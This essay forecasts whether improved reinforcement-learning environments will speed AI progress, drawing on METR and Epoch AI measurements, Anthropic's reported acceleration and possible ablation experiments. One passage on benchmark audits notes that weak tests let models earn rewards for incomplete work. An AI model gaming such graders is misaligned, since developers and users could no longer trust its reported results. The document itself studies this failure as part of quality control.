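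Some ways of making tasks avoid part of this difficulty. In replication training, the grader compares how two programs behave, so the model can organize its code differently from the original. The comparison can still miss differences on inputs that aren't tested. Breaking a program is easier than finding what somebody else broke, so a model can insert bugs into working code to create tasks that are too hard for it to solve reliably. These advantages are much weaker for office work. When DeepSeek's agent invented the tools, tasks and solutions for general environments, it had no finished human work to check them against, so the same misunderstanding could end up in both the solution and the grader.

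Models are also becoming useful for quality control, where people in the industry most need help. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had agents investigate each task several times before a researcher made the final decision. The agents could open the repository, run the tests and study why earlier attempts had failed. This process found 200 broken tasks, about 80% as many as the engineers found. The biggest difference was in tests that check too little. The engineers reported these as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This weakness is worrying because such tests let a model earn rewards for incomplete work.

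OpenAI says models can now find flaws that, until recently, would have been too expensive to look for on this scale. To see how much that could help, suppose one model builds a sound environment 43% of the time, and a second model accepts all the sound ones and catches 80% of the broken ones. About 21% of the accepted environments would still be broken. If the checker caught 95%, only about 6% would be. With a reliable checker, a lab could get a large supply of good environments even from a builder that fails more often than it succeeds.

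### Could the process feed itself?

Better environments produce better models, which could then build better environments. A reader of Greenblatt's essay thought this loop was a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and asked why Greenblatt gave it so little weight.

Greenblatt agrees that the process could make progress faster than exponential, as automating AI research could, but expects the effect to build gradually. Models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build high-quality ones mostly by themselves, so some of the benefit should arrive early. Greenblatt sees no particular threshold at which the rest would suddenly follow. In September 2025 there was little sign that this had sped up progress over the previous year, though Greenblatt thought it was hard to tell.

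Whether the process accelerates or fades depends on how much each round adds to the next. Suppose a lab doubles its supply of good environments, and the improved model can then expand the supply by half as many doublings again. If every later round is also half as large as the one before, the total is

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 doublings.

The feedback has doubled the original gain and then stopped. Growth would continue indefinitely only if each round's gain were at least as large as the last. No published experiment measures the size of each round's gain relative to the last for environments, but there are reasons to expect this ratio to shrink. Each added environment tends to help less than the one before, and improved models need harder tasks. Greenblatt also expects that what companies learn about making training data will transfer less well to models several years later than other improvements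 in methods will.

A gradual process can still have a large effect. Greenblatt thinks better methods of making environments may improve their quality more than higher spending will. With better methods, labs would get more from both their environment budget and their training compute. Reliable automatic checking could be one such method. It is the most likely source of a sudden gain, because a small improvement in the checker can make many existing candidate environments usable. It would help most with software, where labs already have many of the simple tasks they need.

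### How close models are to building environments alone

Greenblatt guessed that engineers take a few days to make a good new class of environments. A model would therefore need a time horizon of at least 24 hours at an 80% success rate to make one mostly on its own. In September 2025, Greenblatt expected models to reach that horizon in perhaps three years.

Models have moved towards this threshold faster than expected. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026. Reaching 24 hours would take 2.6 more doublings. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so models would cross the threshold around the end of 2026 at its doubling time since 2024 (89 days), or in autumn 2027 at its doubling time since 2019 (196 days). METR would have trouble confirming the crossing with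 the tasks it was using in mid-2026, which gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

Naam argues that such extrapolations badly overstate what models can do in practice. Naam estimates that on real work inside the companies, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and nine minutes for Google's. Going from 16 minutes to 24 hours would take 6.5 doublings. At the same two doubling times, counting from October 2026, OpenAI's models would reach the threshold between mid-2028 and spring 2030. Naam also thinks their real-world horizon has recently been growing more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

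It isn't obvious whether Greenblatt's threshold should be measured in the time newcomers take or the time experienced engineers take. METR's times come from newcomers, while people who know the code do most of the work inside a lab. Greenblatt's "few days" is a guess about presumably experienced engineers, which makes the later dates more plausible than METR's chart alone suggests. The threshold may also be too strict if a lab can generate many environments and use a good checker to discard the failures.

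The labs' own reports describe substantial help from AI but not full automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take people four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The category closest to environment building is research infrastructure, where the success rate was 43% between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct. Such mistakes are particularly harmful in an environment, because a hidden mistake in a grader affects every rollout. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR found people at Anthropic mostly using AI as a research assistant,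 with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

The evaluation-design test by Kinniment and colleagues closely resembles environment building, because evaluations and training tasks both need a worthwhile objective and a fair way to score it. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR. Models may therefore be getting better quite quickly at inventing tasks, even if people still have to decide which ones are worth using.

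## What the record of progress since 2024 shows

If better environments can raise AI progress above its trend, measurements of finished models should show it. AI companies have been adding environments since late 2024, so there are now about two years of results. Progress clearly accelerated around the end of 2024 and then stayed fairly steady for more than a year. Signs of a second acceleration have appeared since autumn 2025, but most of the evidence comes from inside one company, which has kept much of it secret.

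### The acceleration of late 2024

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough public analysis of the first break. It found an acceleration on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks. It did not find one on the fourth, WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

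For the mathematics index, Epoch AI had to put tests of very different difficulty on one scale. It assumed that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

p = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* measures how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is the same as in METR's formula, so a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once gives every model an ability score, even if the models took different tests.

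Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that would reach infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's error over the next six months, then added another data point and repeated these steps.

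On the three measures that accelerated, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted progress best. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish a growth rate. The choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because a pair of straight lines means that progress sped up once and then continued at a new, steady rate, while a hyperbola means that it is still speeding up.

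The estimated date of the acceleration also depends on the curve fitted to the data. Epoch AI earlier estimated that ECI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 and time-horizon progress by 40% that October. April is five months before OpenAI released o1, so if the acceleration began in April, reasoning models can't have started it. The April date more likely results from fitting a line with a single bend, which can't jump and so must steepen early to reach o1's score.

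The cause of the acceleration is much harder to establish, because more RL, more inference compute and longer reasoning arrived together. Even an ideal experiment might not fully separate their effects, since RL taught the models to make good use of longer reasoning. Comparing reasoning models with earlier ones provides even weaker evidence about the effect of environments, because the first reasoning models were trained largely on mathematics and coding problems that needed little simulation.

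A single straight line best fitted the whole history of the WeirdML benchmark, even though reasoning models can think at length there too. If longer reasoning alone had caused the acceleration elsewhere, progress on WeirdML should probably have sped up as well. Epoch AI points out that models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and have no outside tools, and that labs haven't focused their RL on that kind of set-up. If that explains the difference, RL sped up progress mainly on the kinds of task that labs trained for. Environments would still be valuable, but the comparison with GPT-3 would be weaker, because it depends on skills carrying over to unfamiliar settings.

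One benchmark is limited evidence for this conclusion. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a break in the trend. WeirdML also allows only five attempts, which limits how much extra inference compute can help. But Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the other three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes RL easiest. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

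### A straight line since o1

Epoch AI has since updated the ECI series with data up to 1 September 2026. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models each set a new record, and Epoch AI finds that a straight line rising 14 points a year fits their scores well. The equivalent line for non-reasoning models rises 6 points a year.

In mid-September 2024 the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the old line at 132.6, so the first jump was roughly 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the old line had continued to June 2026, it would have reached about 144, some 18 points below the new one. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

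A second jump of the same size would be hard to recognize from a single model, since a gain of 4.7 points in June 2026 would have landed just inside Epoch AI's prediction band. But a lasting gain would also have kept later record models well above the line. None of the 13 record models was more than 1.7 points above it or 2.2 points below it, so none arrived more than about six weeks early or eight weeks late.

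This is good evidence that nothing on the scale of the first jump happened again before the summer of 2026. Companies greatly expanded their RL during this period, and their environments expanded from isolated bug fixes to copies of office software. If the environments of 2024 had been so poor that switching to decent ones would produce a large gain, some of that gain should have appeared by then. Someone who expects a jump can reply that the environments of early 2026 were still poor. The ECI trend doesn't rule this out, because a trend can stay steady until just before a jump.

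The ECI rises by roughly the same number of points each year while companies multiply their spending, as one would expect if each tenfold increase in inputs produced about the same gain. The straight line therefore doesn't show that progress came easily. Ord and Greenblatt can both cite this as support, because scaling up got more expensive, as Ord's analysis implies, and companies kept finding enough compute, better methods and better tasks to sustain the trend.

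No model beat Claude Fable 5's June record before Epoch AI collected its data. By 1 September, the record was about 2.7 points, or ten weeks, behind the trend. This doesn't mean much, because the record always falls behind the trend between releases. It had stood for 84 days, compared with 104 days without a new record after o1. The series also ends too early to include the models released that autumn.

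Epoch AI's scores weakly suggest that progress has sped up within the series. A straight line fitted to the six record-setting models up to GPT-5 rises about 14 points a year, and one fitted to the seven that followed rises about 18. The second line is steeper partly because it starts with GPT-5 Pro, which scored unusually low for its date, but without that model the slope is still about 17. Most of the recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so the difference could easily be chance.

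### Time horizons reach the limit of the test

METR's time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at tenfold a year since 2024, up from about threefold before.

The estimates for individual models are much less tidy.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
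| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |

METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 on its older set of tasks, so the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the model had the highest 50% horizon METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was no better than that of older models. METR's range for the 50% horizon extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data.

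In the table, the 50% horizon is 7 to 11 times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with 4 to 6 times in METR's original study. The newer models can therefore do some very long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones, so someone who needs reliable work would have noticed less improvement than the headline figures suggest.

A single model's result is weak evidence of how fast time horizons are growing. Anthropic and OpenAI released the last two models in the table on the same day, six months after GPT-5, whose revised horizon is 3 hours and 34 minutes. Measuring growth from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 104 days, while using GPT-5.3-Codex gives 210 days. The range for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 5 to 66 hours, is consistent with doubling times from about 43 days to a year.

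Better models have made the problem worse. Naam estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. If that is right, the ratios in the table would put its 50% horizon between 28 and 43 hours, but METR trusts its test only up to 16 hours. METR can still show that such a model is very capable, but not whether it is on an 89-day trend or a 170-day one, which is the comparison needed to detect an acceleration. Kinniment and colleagues mention the growing difficulty of measurement in the title of their November 2026 update.

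### Greenblatt's forecasts

Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5 turned out well, but the next forecast, that the time horizon would double about every 170 days, was too cautious. Writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the horizon had doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025, with a large though unreliable jump at the start of 2026. Doubling every three and a half months multiplies the horizon by about 11 in a year, compared with about 4.4 at the forecast rate.

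METR's numbers alone don't clearly refute the 170-day forecast. Applied to GPT-5's revised estimate, the forecast implies a horizon of about seven and a half hours in early February 2026. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and six and a half for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the forecast is well inside the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt revised his view mainly because several models in a row had beaten expectations, on benchmarks and in practical use, and because of what they could do on large projects.

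The bigger error was about easily verified software tasks that don't need new ideas. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on these to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By April 2026 the estimate was about 20 times, with more than 100 times still plausible. If the horizon on METR's tasks is 12 hours, four times that is 48 hours, a little over a working week, and 20 times is 240 hours, about six weeks of full-time work.

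In Greenblatt's own experiments, AI agents worked on two software projects that would each take people somewhere between 3 and 30 years. With a few reminders to keep going and to clean up the code, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. One of the resulting programs beat or nearly beat a commercial product in some respects but had bugs and missing features. On a hard AI research task, the agents made only as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. They struggled to find good ideas and to decide which were worth pursuing.

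Greenblatt attributes the gap to models' ability to check their own work on easily verified tasks. A model can write tests, run them, fix whatever fails and continue for weeks. A bad decision seldom ruins the project, because it will eventually cause a test to fail. Once a model can recover from most of its mistakes, extending its time horizon from one month to two may be easier than extending it from one hour to two, so the horizon can grow faster than exponentially without any sudden improvement in training.

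Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that the model can check for itself from those that only the developer can check during training, and sees a much larger performance gap between these two groups than between the second group and tasks that are hard to check at all. A lab can apply RL to both of the first two groups, so if models mainly needed good training tasks, their performance on the second group should be much closer to the first. The large gap suggests that being able to test and retry during the work explains much of the models' better performance on the first group.

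RL may well have taught models how to use that chance. Mechanize's founders hoped for something similar from replication training, and Greenblatt finds models especially good at replicating existing software. How much labs trained on such tasks isn't public. But if this was the improvement Mechanize had in mind, it arrived over several releases while the ECI stayed on its trend line.

Greenblatt also changed his forecast for overall progress in 2026, from somewhat slower than in 2025 to a good deal faster. He had expected the slowdown partly because RL had already provided its easiest gains. His estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 returned to roughly its level before GPT-5.

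Only part of this revision supports the case for a jump. Greenblatt became more optimistic about how much RL can achieve, but also expects large gains from a scale-up of training compute in 2026, probably mostly in pretraining, and from better scaffolds that let models manage very large tasks. Neither requires better environments, and the post doesn't mention a sudden improvement in environments as a reason for the change.

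Greenblatt also thinks models still have poor judgment in many domains, and that their judgment is improving considerably more slowly than their general ability to act on their own. Greenblatt suggests this is because judgment comes mostly from pretraining, or from RL in the particular domain, and doesn't transfer well to others. If so, environments for new kinds of work could make models much better at that work without helping much elsewhere.

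### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The strongest evidence of a recent acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

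The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. METR compared growth in AECI scores before and after October 2025. It published several ranges for the result, so news reports give different ones.

| What METR estimated | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
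| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The first row's interval covers statistical uncertainty in one analysis. The last row reflects everything METR saw, including evidence it couldn't publish, and is the better figure for Anthropic as a whole. At the lower end of its range, the acceleration would be modest.

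Public scores show a similar change at Anthropic. On Epoch AI's ECI, the company's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as much. These rates are rough because they depend on just three models. Some of the speed-up was also catching up, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind the best model of its time and Claude Fable 5 was the best. The highest score from any company rose by about 18 points a year from September 2025 to June 2026.

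METR offers two other explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Whichever is right, a doubling at Anthropic doesn't mean the whole industry is progressing twice as fast.

For a while, the data also fitted a one-time jump. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum analysis, asked whether this was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored only a point above the old line, but it was a less capable model, so its score was little evidence about the frontier.

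METR's data included three newer models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but hadn't released. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could still explain the public models' results, but the internal models rule that out. The steeper slope therefore better describes Anthropic's progress so far, though with only three extra models, it could still flatten.

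METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic's compute was growing, but no faster than before. The company must therefore have been getting more capability from its compute than expected from the old trend. Better environments could explain this, but so could better algorithms or pretraining data.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the pace has doubled, other causes have added about a fifth of the old pace. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, another forecast that proved too cautious.

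The 80% figure is a rough judgment that rests partly on reports from Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR relied on informal polls and interviews for these ratings and found the answers hard to interpret. If they are even roughly right, a very large gain in individual productivity produced a much smaller gain in the company's overall pace.

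The acceleration may have begun some time before METR's review. Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models hadn't reached its early-warning threshold for AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models already had.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Defending the redactions, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

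The study divides the acceleration by who or what did the work, not by which part of training improved, so it doesn't show how much environments contributed. An AI agent that repairs a faulty grader and one that finds a better training algorithm both count as AI speeding up research. Better environments could therefore account for a large part of the 80% or almost none of it. METR had access to internal RL measurements that might help separate these effects, but the public version doesn't break down the gains this way.

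METR saw no sign that a shortage of data or other possible bottlenecks would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This counts somewhat against the idea that a lack of good environments has been holding back a large gain, at least at Anthropic. But METR isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as Anthropic provided more information, and the details are redacted. Also, a lab that is improving steadily with its current environments could still improve faster with better ones.

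Late 2025 is the most interesting period for the jump view. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in the acceleration then, and Anthropic's billion-dollar plans for environments were reported that September. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that new data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. A large investment in environments could have started it in the same way. The timing is only suggestive, though, because environments bought after September could hardly have done much for models released in October and November.

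## Which observations would tell the views apart

Anthropic's recent speed-up is consistent with all three views about environments. Someone who expects a jump can attribute the speed-up to the company's reported billion-dollar budget for environments, and someone who doesn't can attribute it to AI-assisted research. Narrower observations would distinguish the views more clearly.

| Observation | Better environments bring a jump | Environments sustain the trend | Returns diminish |
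|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress after a surge in environment spending | Rises above the recent trend, once or lastingly | Stays about the same | Falls, unless something else makes up the difference |
| Domains with new environments, compared with domains without | Large gains in both if skills transfer, otherwise mainly in the first | A lead about as large as earlier environments brought | A lead that shrinks with each round |
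| Kinds of task the model never trained on | Improve sharply once training is varied enough | Keep improving at the recent pace | Improve less and less |
| Gain from newer environments at fixed compute | Much larger than the gain from the previous collection | About the same as before | Smaller than before |

Labs increase spending every year, so a "surge" here means that spending grows faster than it had been growing. Everyone expects a model to get better at spreadsheets after a lab adds spreadsheet environments, so that improvement alone doesn't favor any view. Comparing the size of the gain with the gain from the last round of environments would help tell the views apart.

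### Why the overall trend can't decide

The ECI could rise at the same rate whether environments were becoming more or less productive, because changes in other sources of progress could offset the difference. Suppose it rises 14 points in each of two years. To use invented numbers, environments might contribute 5 points in the first year, while pretraining, longer reasoning and AI-assisted research together contribute 9. In the second year, environments might contribute 9 points because labs finally have good ones, while the other three sources contribute 5. Or environments might contribute only 1 point while the other sources contribute 13.

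More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because each new score reflects only the combined effect of all the causes. Statistics could separate the causes if they changed at different times, but a lab with more money tends to buy more of everything at once. Epoch AI raises a similar problem with estimates of how fast AI software improves. Data on released models can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the methods of its time, so finding out would take an experiment.

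### Changing only the environments

The cleanest experiment is an ablation that changes only the environments. A lab trains two copies of one base model, one on last year's environments and the other on this year's, with the same algorithm and the same amount of RL compute. It then tests both on tasks from neither collection.

The lab needs at least three collections, say from 2024, 2025 and 2026, because all three views allow the newer of two collections to be better. If the models trained on them score 40%, 46% and 52%, environments are improving steadily, as Greenblatt expects. Scores of 40%, 46% and 65% would support a jump, and 40%, 46% and 48% would suggest diminishing returns.

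The choice of base model can distort the result. Vendors build new tasks to challenge current models, so an older base model may fail nearly all of them and learn almost nothing. A newer base model may already pass most of the old tasks, which makes the old collection look worthless. A lab should therefore run the experiment with both an older and a newer base model, and distrust the result if the two disagree.

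Another problem is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which a model continues to predict text, usually newer or more specialized text. Kourabi and Patel report that labs include rollouts from earlier RL runs in that text. A base model trained on these rollouts has already learned something from the old environments, so practicing in them again will help it less.

Equal compute can also mean unequal numbers of attempts. If tasks in the new collection take five times as many tokens, the same compute allows only a fifth as many rollouts. Comparing the collections at equal compute is right for a lab deciding what to buy, but it may hide how much a model learns from each attempt.

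Academic groups have run experiments like this on small models with software-generated environments. Epoch AI suggests running ablations at larger scales. These would be expensive at a leading lab because each collection of environments needs its own substantial training run.

### Comparing domains before and after environments arrive

Labs don't add environments for every kind of work at the same time, which allows an easier comparison that economists call difference-in-differences. It uses the change in a domain without new environments to estimate how much a domain with them would have changed anyway.

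| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, with new environments | 30% | 54% | 24 points |
| Insurance claims, without | 32% | 42% | 10 points |
| Difference between the gains | | | 14 points |

The estimated effect of the spreadsheet environments is 14 points, not 24. This assumes that both domains would otherwise have improved equally, which earlier releases can help check. If spreadsheets had gained 8 points in the previous release and claims 6, spreadsheets were already gaining 2 points more per release, and 12 would be a better estimate.

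Transfer between domains is a more serious problem. Suppose both domains would have gained 4 points without the new environments, and that practicing on spreadsheets added 20 points there and 6 on insurance claims. These effects would produce the scores in the table, but the method would estimate the effect on spreadsheets at 14 points instead of 20. If the environments had added 20 points in both domains, the estimate would be zero, and the method would fail to detect the kind of jump that the GPT-3 comparison predicts.

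Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity results show how hard it is to find a clean comparison domain. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it didn't train the model specifically for cyber tasks, yet the model did better on them than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the improvement probably reflects general capability. But finding a security flaw has a lot in common with debugging, and coding was one of the areas where Opus 5 improved most. Its training data also ran to May 2026, four months later than Opus 4.8's, so RL wasn't the only change.

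Labs buy environments for domains where customers will pay or where they expect quick progress, and some of those domains would have improved faster than others even without them. Outsiders also rarely know when a lab started training on an environment. If they guess too late a date, their "before" score already includes part of the gain, and they underestimate the environment's effect.

### Comparing models that share a base

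When a lab releases several models built on one base, the differences between them can't come from a new pretraining run. Kourabi and Patel believe OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. They conclude that post-training and more RL compute alone drove 18 months of progress. ChinaTalk says the same of Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Neither source publishes evidence for its claim.

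The OpenAI claim is plausible for models up to GPT-5 and fits Epoch AI's account of how OpenAI concentrated on post-training. But the training data changed. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), GPT-4o's knowledge ends in October 2023 and GPT-5's in September 2024. Kourabi and Patel attribute such changes to mid-training, for which they expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens, 17 to 33 times as many as in GPT-3's entire training run. So "post-training alone" is too strong even on their own account.

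The claim about Opus 5 and 5.5 is harder to check. Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 in its system card as an upgrade to Opus 5, which could mean more training on the same base or a new base. The two models came out only 60 days apart, but Anthropic could have started pretraining a new base much earlier. Temso's *AI Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Anthropic's autumn models, a month later than Opus 5's. Either mid-training or a new pretraining run could explain the later cutoff.

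Companies now publish summaries of their training data under the EU's AI Act, but these don't settle whether two models share a base either. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says GPT-5.5 isn't a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. That supports the view that GPT-5.5 started a new line, but doesn't show that GPT-5.6 continued it. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists the "model dependencies" for Opus 5 as "Not applicable". A company could give that answer for two models built separately from one unreleased base, since neither would be a fine-tune of the other.

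Models with different bases can have the same cutoff date. Anthropic lists January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, although Fable belongs to a more expensive tier and is probably a different size. Testing what a model knows about dated events can reveal more than the listed cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models often have several partial cutoffs, left by different phases of training. Two models with the same early cutoff and different later ones would be good candidates for a shared base with fresh mid-training.

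Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are a promising pair to compare. They came out 73 days apart, and Anthropic lists the same training cutoff (August 2025) and reliable knowledge cutoff (May 2025) for both. METR's estimate of the time horizon more than doubled between them, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Anthropic also increased the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million and doubled the maximum answer length, so some of the gain may have come from letting the model work for longer.

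Even a confirmed pair doesn't isolate the effect of environments, because a lab can also change its RL compute, its algorithms and the worked examples its models imitate. The tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, for example, would probably have brought a large gain even with unchanged environments.

The gain between two such models isn't a reliable upper limit on what environments contributed, either. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex command-line tasks, and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026). But Opus 5.5 usually uses fewer tokens. In one code audit described in Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5 used 2.5 times as many. With equal inference compute, the 14-point gap might have been larger. Anthropic also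 warns that differences in benchmark scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use.

Pairs of models that share a base are more useful for comparing domains. If one model improves on the other much more at spreadsheets than at insurance claims, a new pretraining run can't be the reason. A difference-in-differences estimate from such a pair would still have to account for transfer between domains.

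### Comparing labs that buy at different times

If one lab buys finance environments in January and another in July, the first lab's models should pull ahead in finance, and the second lab's should start catching up after July. Labs probably differ enough to make this comparison. For example, Anthropic buys early, while Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used only about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pretraining.

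But the labs don't learn independently, because they share vendors. As ChinaTalk points out, an exclusive contract stops a vendor from selling an identical copy, but a vendor that has built one imitation of PowerPoint can avoid the same mistakes in the next. The July buyer may therefore get a better environment than the January buyer did, and both will show gains that partly reflect the vendor's experience.

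A late lab can also improve without buying anything by training its model to imitate a competitor's finished slide decks. ChinaTalk reports mixed evidence on how much this matters. Mistral's Large 4 gained mostly from RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from imitating examples. Purchase dates are also a poor guide to when training begins to help, because OpenAI uses data from one product's training in mid-training for other products.

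Comparing labs can produce absurd results if their other differences are ignored. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that difference as one month of progress would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. But OpenAI and xAI presumably differed in many ways before either model came out.

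Expiring exclusive contracts might provide a better test. When a lab's exclusive rights to an environment end and competitors can buy it, the competitors' gains in that domain could show how much the environment itself improves models. This test would require contract dates, which vendors and labs don't normally publish.

### How much one strong release should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a person's beliefs should shift when a model lands well above the trend, a result often taken as proof that something has changed. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives the jump view a 20% chance of being right, the trend view 50% and diminishing returns 30%.

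Suppose also that an unusually strong release has a 30% chance of appearing in the next few months if the jump view is right. The chance isn't higher because the improved environments may not have reached that particular model. It is 20% on the trend view and 15% with diminishing returns, since a new base model or AI-assisted research could produce a strong release anyway. After seeing one, the probability of the jump view is

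(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15) ≈ 29%.

The table compares this with a successful ablation, in which the newest environments produce a much larger gain than the previous collection did. Both updates start from the same beliefs.

| View | Initial belief | Chance of a strong release | Belief after seeing one | Chance of a large ablation gain | Belief after seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
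| Jump | 20% | 30% | 29% | 60% | 65% |
| Trend continues | 50% | 20% | 49% | 10% | 27% |
| Diminishing returns | 30% | 15% | 22% | 5% | 8% |

After the strong release, the trend view is still much more likely than the jump view, while the ablation makes the jump view the most likely. Three independent strong releases would raise the probability of the jump view to about 52%, but strong releases usually aren't independent, because one expansion of pretraining compute or one better algorithm can improve several models in a row.

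Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is less informative than it looks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports 70.6%, compared with 10.3% for Sonnet 5. But Opus 5.5 had scored 66.4% six days earlier, so the best available score rose by only about four points. The smaller model may have learned from a larger one, or Anthropic may have trained it much more on this kind of task. Picking the most striking score from dozens of releases weakens the evidence further, because at least one release will nearly always show a large jump.

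### Who could collect the evidence

The labs hold the most useful data. They already run ablations to decide which environments to keep, and they know how much they spend in each domain and when they began training on it. They also know what share of their compute goes to RL. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a gain came from better tasks or from more attempts at them.

A lab could publish some of this without revealing how its environments work. The most informative single number might be the gain from its newest collection of environments divided by the gain from the previous one, with the base model and compute held fixed. A ratio far above 1 would support the prediction of a jump, and one clearly below 1 would suggest diminishing returns. An outside evaluator such as METR, which has already seen internal RL measurements at Anthropic, could check the calculation.

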